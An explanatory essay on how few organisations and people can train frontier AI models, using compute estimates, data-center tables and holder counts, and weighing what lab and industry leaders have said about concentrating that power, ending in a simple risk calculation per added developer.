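# How few people should be able to train frontier AI models, and whether AI labs can be trusted with that power

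## Defining the capability and counting who has it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in 2023, and so was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in early 2025. To train a model, developers start with a huge set of numbers and use computers to adjust them repeatedly until the model is good at predicting the text, code and images it is shown. Further training turns this predictor into a model that answers questions or writes software. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the work that produced them.

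Only a few organisations can train models at this scale, and people disagree about whether that is reassuring or dangerous. Having more developers creates more chances for one of them to do something reckless, but if there are only two or three, whoever runs them gains a great deal of power over everyone else. Who can train frontier models at a given time is a factual question, separate from who should be able to. The answer is easy to get wrong because people quote figures for models, companies, data centers and engineers as if they all measured the same thing.

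### What a frontier training run takes

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it used. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. People often confuse this with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3 about 4.6×10²⁶, some 22 times as much. Regulators set compute thresholds, amounts above which a rule applies, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act.

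A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 Nvidia H100s about 29 days. The H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and 40% of the peak is a fair guess for real training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform about 4×10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the run in 2.5 million seconds. Developers pack the chips into very large data centers because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

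Those data centers need a lot of electricity. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the 100,000-chip cluster above would draw about 110 megawatts.

The best-organised cost projection is in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by academics and policy researchers, several of them at Oxford. They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cluster it runs on will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. But the final run is a small part of what a developer spends, so a firm that could afford one frontier run might never be able to afford a second. OpenAI has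 committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 most of its research compute went on experiments rather than final training runs.

The cost of data and people is harder to estimate. Most training data is already public, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, and the expensive part is private data, especially labelling and annotation by experts. They also think Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. If they are right, an organisation needs more than chips and money to train frontier models.

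### Who counts as a holder

A holder is an organisation that can decide on its own to start a frontier training run. It need not own the hardware, and owning the hardware does not by itself make an organisation a holder. Neither does having a good model, since anyone can download and modify an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) without being able to train its successor.

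Compute ownership can both overstate and understate a company's ability to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. Oracle, for example, owns an enormous site in Texas and rents it to OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly frontier developers, yet they own very little of the compute they use.

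A lab with a signed lease, a staff and a training plan mostly decides for itself which model to train. But a landlord such as a cloud provider can cut the lab off, and a lab without a replacement site would then be unable to continue. The landlord is therefore a possible veto-holder, but it counts as a holder of the capability only if it also has the people and the know-how to train a frontier model itself.

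### States, organisations, executives, insiders

"How few" can refer to states with the necessary compute on their territory, to holders, to the executives who can order a run, or to insiders. An insider is someone within a holder who has enough access to steal, misuse or redirect its models or compute, such as an engineer who can read the weights or a cluster administrator.

The count for OpenAI varies widely with the unit chosen. It is one for states (the United States) and one for organisations. Presumably only a handful of executives could commit a large share of the company's machines to a single run for months: the chief executive, the heads of research and computing, and perhaps two or three others. Insiders probably number in the hundreds. The last two figures are guesses at the order of magnitude, since leading labs closely guard the structure of their training teams, according to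 Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Total headcount would be a poor substitute because most employees have no access to the weights.

So two people can agree on every fact about OpenAI while one of them says "one" and the other says "hundreds".

These counts can also change independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five labs, each with five executives who can order a run and 400 insiders. If all five merged, the number of labs would fall from five to one and the number of executives from 25 to perhaps five, but there would still be 2,000 insiders unless the merged company removed their access. Someone who wants "fewer people" to have this capability might welcome the merger or find it useless, depending on which people they mean.

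### How many organisations can do it now

The firmest count of holders is five. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. In H100-equivalents, the median figures are:

| Developer | Compute in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
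| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the two are almost equally likely to rank first. The five names on the list are more certain. Even the smallest of the five had over a third of the compute of the largest.

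The count is at least five. Microsoft and Amazon also own vast amounts of hardware and compete for the same researchers, but whether either could start a frontier run tomorrow depends on what it has promised its cloud customers, and outsiders can't see those contracts. In China, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of large data centers. On the assumptions used above, that site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 22 days. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and two or three Chinese companies brings the total to about ten, which is a generous count.

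The count also depends on where the threshold is set. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 40 hours. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 GPUs, could do the same in roughly four months if it ran nothing else and its chips matched the H100. An organisation with Jupiter's capacity could therefore cross a 10²⁶ threshold while remaining far from the frontier.

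The best-known projection in the field, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), counts models, and one developer can release several a year. It projects 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and, in its median scenario, 235 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. The projection covers only "notable" models, which are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise significant. The count is also cumulative, so models stay in it even if their developer stops training new ones. Inflection, a start-up, trained two models at about 10²⁵ FLOP and then lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, but its models still count.

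The same projection also covers the number of models each year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. This figure gets less attention, but it is much more relevant to how few people can train frontier models. The historical median is three. For 2030, Epoch AI assumes 11 in the median scenario, 3 in the conservative one and 56 in the aggressive one. The number of models near the frontier may therefore hardly grow, even as the number above a fixed compute threshold grows very fast.

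The available data can't settle whether the projection has held up. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from twelve developers in four countries: the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Only two entries, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10²⁶. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is a speculative 1.5×10²⁶, with a plausible range that extends down to half the threshold. Two models by mid-2025 is compatible with ten by the end of the year but does little to confirm it. Developers also disclose so little that Epoch often has to infer training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

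*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separately forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. This is again a count of models, at a tenth of the threshold.

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview from the days of GPT-4, compute governance researcher Lennart Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. He was talking about runs that cost single-digit millions of dollars. Two months on 1,000 H100s comes to about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of 10²⁶, so his estimate was for much smaller runs.

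### The largest clusters, and the countries they stand in

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the capacities of the three largest AI data centers by power as of November 2026. Epoch AI's table of sites lists their owners and users.

| Site | Power for computing | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
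| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI says the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. Colossus 2 comes first if the sites are ranked by computing capacity instead of power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A site also does not correspond to a single training run, because operators split these facilities among many jobs and customers. Anthropic uses two of the three sites but owns neither, so a list of owners would omit it.

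The lead also changes hands quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

All three sites are in the United States, and so, by recent estimates, is most of the world's AI compute. Abecassis and colleagues estimated the US share of global AI compute at about 75% in November 2025, with China at 15% and the EU at 5%. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use different data and count different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't show that China's share fell.

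The blueprint's shares are safer to use than its totals. Its chart shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025. Two months later, OpenAI alone was using more than that, even at the low end of Epoch's range, so the chart must rest on a partial list of clusters. The shares can still be about right if the list misses similar fractions everywhere.

China's total is especially uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. That implies a national total near two million, which is not much more than OpenAI alone had and is divided among many companies.

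Two states have frontier-scale developers on their territory, and one is far ahead, though neither government can necessarily order a training run. Who ought to have the capability is a separate question. Abecassis and colleagues argue, on grounds of sovereignty and security, that middle-sized economies should pool their chips and researchers and become a third power in AI, starting from their current shares of compute.

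### The "couple hundred people"

Another widely circulated number is a different count, of people with the expertise to train cutting-edge models. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?* quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have that expertise.

The remark most likely comes from Bindley's *The Fight for AI Talent*, a Wall Street Journal article of March 2024. Rao, then head of generative AI at the software company Databricks, was estimating the supply of job candidates. In the passage that Slashdot reproduced, the reporter paraphrases him as saying there "might be" only a couple of hundred qualified people among candidates who had trained large language models from scratch or could help with hard problems such as hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Nine months later, an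 interviewer for The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024) asked him whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he said "Yeah".

Both figures are informed guesses from someone who was trying to hire these people, and both are about two years old. "A few hundred, under a thousand" is a reasonable reading of them for 2024. The figures don't count the people with access to model weights, which a brilliant researcher between jobs lacks and a cluster administrator who has never designed a model may have. They also don't measure control over training. A researcher with rare skills can't start a billion-dollar run unless an employer provides the machines, so a shortage of skill doesn't support the claim about who runs the world in The Blaze's headline.

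The scarcity gives researchers bargaining power. Rao told The Verge that a single researcher's ideas can change a whole product. He expected the supply of people who can build and manage the infrastructure to grow, but said that finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James".

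## Checking what industry leaders have said

Naveen Rao was guessing how many people can train a frontier model, not how many should be able to. No leader of a frontier lab appears to have said how many trusted people should control frontier training, though critics often attribute the view that only a few should to the heads of the AI labs, above all Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The small numbers in circulation are estimates of how many people have the skill. Brookings' *Researchers united*, for instance, cites an unnamed technologist who said that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, about half of Rao's figure.

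Industry leaders' statements are messier. Some are forecasts, some are policy, and a surprising number are one executive's description of what another thinks. Nearly everyone involved has a financial stake in the answer.

### "The only private company"

The most provocative of these statements is hearsay. Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the technology and business podcast *All-In* on 14 August 2026 that multiple people he trusted had told him Amodei had said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the line in English, and *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) gives a longer extract in Chinese. Baker called this a "maximalist" vision, in which there would be only Anthropic and the world's governments. He added that he probably wouldn't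 bet on it, since Anthropic was still a long way from landing rockets.

The claim is about companies of every kind, not about training compute. That is why one of the hosts, Jason Calacanis, objected that other firms would still want to deliver burritos and drive people home. Even if Amodei said it word for word, he was making a hedged prediction about how the economy might end up, and he left open how many governments would train their own models.

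Baker gave no date, setting or exact wording for the remark, and he didn't name his informants. Although he had several, they may all have heard the story from one person.

Two Anthropic employees flatly denied the claim. Sholto Douglas, a researcher, wrote that the story was completely false and that whoever had told Baker was lying. He added that economic concentration of power was among the company's biggest worries and that governments shouldn't let any firm have so much influence. Sasha de Marigny, the head of communications, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". These denials are some evidence against it, but neither employee can have heard every private conversation Amodei has had, and de Marigny's job is to protect the company's name. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, pointed out that Amodei himself never directly addressed the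 claim, as Kahn reported. Neither of the two long posts Amodei wrote in response addresses it directly.

Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight" and then said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* describes this as a retraction. If so, it was a partial one, because Baker stopped vouching for the story without saying his informants were wrong. The remark attributed to Amodei remains unproven, so it doesn't belong on a list of his views.

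The story also changed as people repeated it over four days. The headline of 瓦砾村夫's article translates as "Dario says Anthropic may become the world's only company, Musk responds", which leaves out Baker's informants and attributes the claim directly to Amodei. Musk's response was a joke that the most entertaining outcome is the most likely. Kahn described a vision in which only Anthropic and the US government decided who could have very powerful AI, whereas Baker, in the longer extract, spoke of governments in the plural and didn't mention access. Kahn also credited Amodei with saying that a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies, but that clarification appears in neither of Amodei's posts.

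Both sides had a financial stake. Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with Anthropic but also rents computing capacity to it, so Anthropic's success could both hurt and help his investment. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for wanting to take over the rest of the economy would have been awkward.

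### Whether rules have to concentrate power

Baker then made a better argument, which doesn't depend on what Amodei may have said in private. He wrote that anyone who thinks AI is dangerous can either regulate it, which leaves it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians, or spread it widely. He acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides and chose spreading it. He wanted as many AIs as possible to exist, to raise the odds that one would share his values, and he thought they could keep each other in check as people do. He found this idea of a balance of power in an essay by Amodei, who had raised it as an objection some readers might make.

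Baker was counting AI systems, though, and a handful of organizations could control a huge number of them. One company could use a single cluster to supply a thousand models that each behave differently.

Amodei replied on X on 15 August, calling the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it a "false choice".

The first half is about what regulation does. Silicon Valley, in his account, treats regulation as a synonym for regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest firms bend the rules to keep competitors out. He thinks the effect depends on what the rules contain. Fair institutions can take power away from individuals, he argued, and his "crude analogy" was the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. He then listed proposals that Anthropic had designed, he said, to slow the leading labs and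 help smaller ones:

- SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, exempts companies below a threshold that he gave as $500 million.
- The testing that Anthropic wants from the US government would be stricter for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.
- "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed in July, would in Anthropic's preferred version slow the very best models and leave the ones catching up alone.

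Even without regulation, Amodei wrote, AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power" because of scaling laws, which describe how models predictably improve as developers use more compute. If capability follows compute, the organisations with the most compute pull ahead. He thought publishing model weights would help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips, which means roughly the same labs plus perhaps the hardware suppliers. Douglas had made the same point in the exchange.

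The argument about open weights holds up. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of a free model than a university can. Baker's second option, spreading AI widely, adds users and people who can modify models, which matters for other reasons, but it doesn't by itself add any holders.

The critics' claim that Amodei wants regulation to limit the number of frontier developers is harder to judge. The five developers with the most compute are all far too large for a $500 million exemption, so rules of this kind would apply to them. If the exemption depends on revenue, as Amodei describes, a start-up with billions from investors and no sales could attempt a frontier training run without being subject to the rules. Slowing only the leaders would also let others catch up. Taken at face value, these policies would increase the number of developers near the frontier.

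But an exemption wouldn't help a firm afford a cluster. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cluster behind the leading run in 2026 would cost $5.7 billion, and a firm that can raise that much can also hire staff to handle the paperwork. This weakens the regulatory capture argument too, since paperwork is a trivial barrier next to the hardware. Delay is a more serious barrier. Kahn quotes Sacks as warning that an AI regulator, "a DMV for AI", would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the United States against China. If a $5.7 billion cluster lasts four years, it loses about $3.9 million of its value a day, or nearly $120 million a month. The true cost of a delay is lower because the owner can use the machines for something else while one model waits, but the wait would hurt a challenger with a single product more than it would hurt Google.

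Kahn sided with Amodei on this, writing that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He granted that large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist in an industry that is cheap to enter, but this may not hold for one that costs $5.7 billion to enter.

Eran Shir, the founder of the technology company Nexar, raised an objection that Amodei's post doesn't answer. Shir wrote that people who favour centralised and heavily regulated AI should explain why those best at training models would also be best at deciding how society uses them. He said he would take Amodei's case much more seriously if Anthropic announced, in the filing for its share sale, that a public committee of experts and representatives would decide what happens to its models, but he doubted that it would. Amodei's post is about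 rules that constrain a lab from outside, whereas Shir was asking who makes the decisions inside one, which makes the number of executives the relevant count.

### What Amodei has said in his own name

Amodei's other statements mostly express worry about the concentration of power. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on the podcast *WTF Is*, that there was "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power", which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026) reported the interview in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. Amodei was describing the current leaders of AI companies, himself included, and didn't say in those remarks how many there should be.

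Amodei (2026) had given his reasons at greater length a month earlier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to handle it. He also warned that if very few people hold most of the wealth, they can steer policy, ordinary people lose the leverage that their work now gives them, and the social contract that democracy depends on may stop working. He wrote of personal fortunes "well into the trillions", and said that he and his six co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

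Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described Amodei's position very differently. According to a post by the X account X Freeze, which 瓦砾村夫 reproduced, Huang said in effect that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. X Freeze is anonymous and was recalling the remarks about a year later, and even a perfect transcript would mainly be evidence of Huang's views rather than Amodei's. Sacks gave a shorter version in August 2026, writing that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", again without quoting him.

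On 27 July, however, Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. His exception for dangerous capabilities could come to cover every model near the frontier. In the same statement, he asked for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and on the chips that help China build powerful open-weight models.

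His support for chip controls is the closest he comes in these statements to asking for fewer frontier developers. A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips can't start a frontier training run. He is distinguishing between countries, though, and the developers he would keep from the frontier are in China. He might well favour many American developers and few Chinese ones, and neither "concentrate" nor "distribute" would describe that position.

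It would also suit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has a clear interest in limits on distillation. The open-weight dispute began when Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei told Kamath that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". His critics reply that frightening governments into strict rules is the most commercial thing an established lab could do. Neither argument shows whether a given proposal is good, and some of Anthropic's proposals would cost it money.

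Dario Amodei has been more candid than most about whether people trust companies like his. He wrote in August that AI's bad reputation is "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that his remedy was to skip the glossy advertising and actually cure cancer. Curing cancer would be wonderful and would prove that the labs are competent, but it wouldn't show that a lab would use enormous power with restraint. People need to know that before they agree to let only a few hold such power.

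### Altman's warnings

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been warning against concentrated control since at least 2023. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* covered his appearance at that year's Bloomberg Technology Summit under the headline "You should not trust Sam Altman". In the magazine's paraphrase, his view was that control of large models must pass to all people in the near future. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same year, was more cautious. In it, OpenAI called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits for those systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

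By 2026 the theme had become OpenAI policy. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* reported on a June post in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, should empower billions of people instead of staying with a handful of companies or governments. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI rejects power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals" and gives safety as one reason, arguing that more of the world can help build defences if power is widely spread.

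Altman returned to the subject on 23 August, eight days after Amodei's post, telling the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) described his worry as a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* presented the remarks as a probable reference to Amodei, which is an inference. In September he wrote on X that AI could go very badly in two ways: humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to force a single set of values on the rest of humanity. He wanted a "narrow middle path" between the two. He also mentioned the danger of a single lab becoming too powerful, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of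 US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

Altman has been consistent in these statements about what should happen, but they don't commit OpenAI to wanting more developers able to train frontier models. A company can give billions of people access to its models and still be the only one able to train them. "Broadly distributed" power could mean wide use, public votes on how models behave, or many independent developers, and only the last would change how many developers can train frontier models. OpenAI probably had more compute in use than any other developer at the end of 2025, so it can promote wide access without weakening its position, and earn a good deal of extra revenue from it. Warning about one lab having too much power also serves OpenAI's interests when a rival is ahead.

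Altman has also asked for trust. He told a conference in San Francisco in mid-September that he was "very confident" in the industry's ability to develop AI safely, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict his warnings, since a lab might keep its models from causing accidents and still hold more power than it should. But someone who accepts the warnings has less reason to accept his assurance as enough. Altman seemed to recognize this, since his September posts backed independent auditors and a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

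Both men have since moved further towards limits on the technology itself. On 30 November Altman called for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures improve. The same day Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on AI development. He said that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its alignment and the security around its weights, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, covered both announcements and was somewhat amused that the people asking for a slowdown were the ones leading development. Developers could follow Altman's limit on capability or Amodei's limit on pace just as easily whether five or fifty of them were able to train frontier models.

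### The case that AI is too powerful to centralise

Other executives have argued for spreading AI. On 24 July 2026 Huang rallied companies behind a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", arguing that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed. Baker later said that essentially every large company except Anthropic had signed, though Xataka lists Amazon as another holdout. Four days after Huang's letter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that putting "personal superintelligence" in many people's hands would help to stop a few firms and states from controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

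In his argument with Amodei, Baker quoted the sharpest passage of Zuckerberg's manifesto, where Zuckerberg objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that extreme concentration of power is the only safe course. Zuckerberg wrote that people have tried trusting absolute power to be enlightened and benevolent, and that historically it hasn't gone well. This is a good argument against proposals for a single unchecked developer, but Amodei hadn't proposed that. Zuckerberg's alternative has the same gap as Altman's, because even if everyone had a personal superintelligence, Meta could still have trained it.

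Huang's interest is the easiest to see. Nvidia is the biggest maker of AI chips, so it gains customers when more organisations train and run models, and it would do badly with only two buyers. In September he said "we don't need new laws" and argued that market forces already make companies wait until a product is ready, The Irish Times reported. That might be true of a chatbot that would embarrass its maker, but market forces are worse at preventing harm to people who never bought the product. Those harms are why anyone suggests limiting frontier training to a few organisations. Meta had less compute in use than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic at the end of 2025, so Zuckerberg was speaking for a company that was trying to catch up.

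### Konwinski's alternative

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026 by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and of the AI search company Perplexity, is the fullest reply from someone who takes the dangers seriously. Konwinski concedes that more capable systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that anyone who believes this will understandably want to centralise access. But he argues that this instinct has become one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. He says people ask how to keep powerful systems away from bad actors and forget to ask who ends up with the power.

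Konwinski's main example is Anthropic's plan to degrade some of its product's answers, without telling users, when they appeared to be using it to train competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers protested. Konwinski objects mainly that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and is less interested in whether the plan was wise. He argues that a company that controls access to the frontier can start to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. He thinks many lab leaders are thoughtful and serious, but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system".

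He attributes the drift towards concentration to incentives and costs, and doesn't accuse anyone of a plot. A new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and the universities whose research made these systems possible can hardly get access to them. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where a scientist who wants to do frontier work has to join one of a handful of secretive companies.

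Konwinski's essay makes two main arguments. The first is that the internet could have become a closed system belonging to telecom and computing companies, but people such as Vint Cerf, who helped develop its protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web, made choices that kept it open to anyone. Cloud computing and much of the software industry grew on top of it. The second is that "safety is error correction." Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so if AI threatens the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it.

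The internet comparison is the weaker argument because anyone with an ordinary computer could use Cerf's protocols, but nobody can train a frontier model on one. Openness alone therefore doesn't answer Amodei's point about compute. The error-correction argument is stronger, but it is a better case for open research than for more training runs. Aviation combines open investigation of crashes with strict licensing of aircraft. Unlike an airline that grounds a faulty plane, a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

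Konwinski's remedy takes account of some of this, which makes the essay better than a plea for openness. He proposes a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, the best existing models and operational support, with money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He rejects "openness at all costs". The commons would have its own chips, so it would change who can train models.

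The commons probably wouldn't amount to another holder. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, but hopes that having relatively few resources would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the labs overlook. To keep up, the commons would have to keep buying new clusters, and Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of the leading one to more than triple between 2026 and 2028. With less money, it could still examine the labs' models, publish its findings and train scientists who are independent of the labs. That would help with error correction but wouldn't add another holder.

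Konwinski has interests here too, which he doesn't discuss in the essay. Databricks and Perplexity both sell products that run partly on other developers' models, so they benefit when no small group can cut off their access. He had also spent the previous day at Open Frontier, a meeting where participants resolved to create the commons he describes. He doesn't say how many developers would be enough.

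The table sorts the main statements by what each speaker was counting and by how directly the words reached the public.

| Unit | Speaker and date | Claim | Should or will | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the skill | Unnamed technologist, undated | Maybe 100 people can make a state-of-the-art model | Neither; an estimate | Relayed, anonymous |
| Leaders of AI companies | Amodei, February 2026 | Uncomfortable with how few there are | Neither; a worry about the present | Own words, in an interview |
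| All private companies | Amodei, according to Baker, August 2026 | Anthropic might be the only one left | Will | Hearsay; Anthropic denies it |
| AI developers | Amodei, according to Huang, 2025 | Only Anthropic should build AI | Should | A rival's description, relayed by an X account |
| AI developers and chip owners | Amodei, August 2026 | AI concentrates power by itself; rules can restrain the leaders | Both | Own post |
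| States | Amodei, July 2026 | Tighter chip controls on China | Should | Own post, as reported |
| Not stated | Altman, 2023 | Control of large models must pass to everyone | Should | Magazine's summary |
| Companies or people | Altman, August 2026 | A handful must not control AI | Should | Interview, partly quoted |
| Person, company or country | Altman, September 2026 | None should be able to impose its worldview | Should | Own posts, as reported |
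| Open-weight models | Huang, July 2026 | Keep them available | Should | Reporter's summary of his case |
| Companies and governments | Zuckerberg, July 2026 | Spread AI so that a handful don't control the future | Should | Reporter's summary of his manifesto |
| Private labs | Konwinski, July 2026 | Build a research commons outside them | Should | Own essay |

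## Estimating the danger of each added developer

People who want only a few frontier developers rarely say how many would be too many. They argue that each added developer is one more organisation that could train a model it can't control or publish weights it can't take back. If each developer has even a small chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, such as a severe pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI, then adding developers raises the overall chance of one. The argument doesn't require any developer to be malicious, and thieves and rogue insiders only add to the danger.

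### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of N holders has the same yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that what happens at one holder has no bearing on the others. A holder gets through one year safely with probability 1−p. All of them get through T years with probability (1−p)^(NT), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1−(1−p)^(NT). With p at 0.1% and T at ten years, the results are:

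| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 200 | 86% |

The first few holders add about one percentage point each. Later ones add less, but only because a catastrophe has probably happened already.

The same formula gives the maximum number of holders, N, for a highest acceptable risk r: N is ln(1−r) divided by T×ln(1−p). With p = 0.1%, a tolerance of 5% over ten years gives 5.1, so at most five holders. This matches the firmest count of today's holders, but only by coincidence, because the result depends on the p chosen. The same tolerance allows 51 holders if p is 0.01%, and none if p is 1%, since even a single holder would then carry a risk of nearly 10%.

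The estimate therefore depends entirely on p, which no one has measured; the 0.1% figure is an assumption. The record so far is too short to help. Five holders over three years make 15 holder-years without a catastrophe, but even if the yearly chance were 18% per holder, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time.

Calculating p from theory is no easier. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a similar attempt by the Manhattan Project. Some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, resolved to stop if the chance exceeded about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the project continued. Polborn, an economist, calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had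 the right model. Bomb designers later treated one isotope in a hydrogen bomb's fuel as nearly inert, and the test yielded 250% of what they had calculated, even though they had a better theory of nuclei than anyone has of AI models.

### When the most optimistic lab decides

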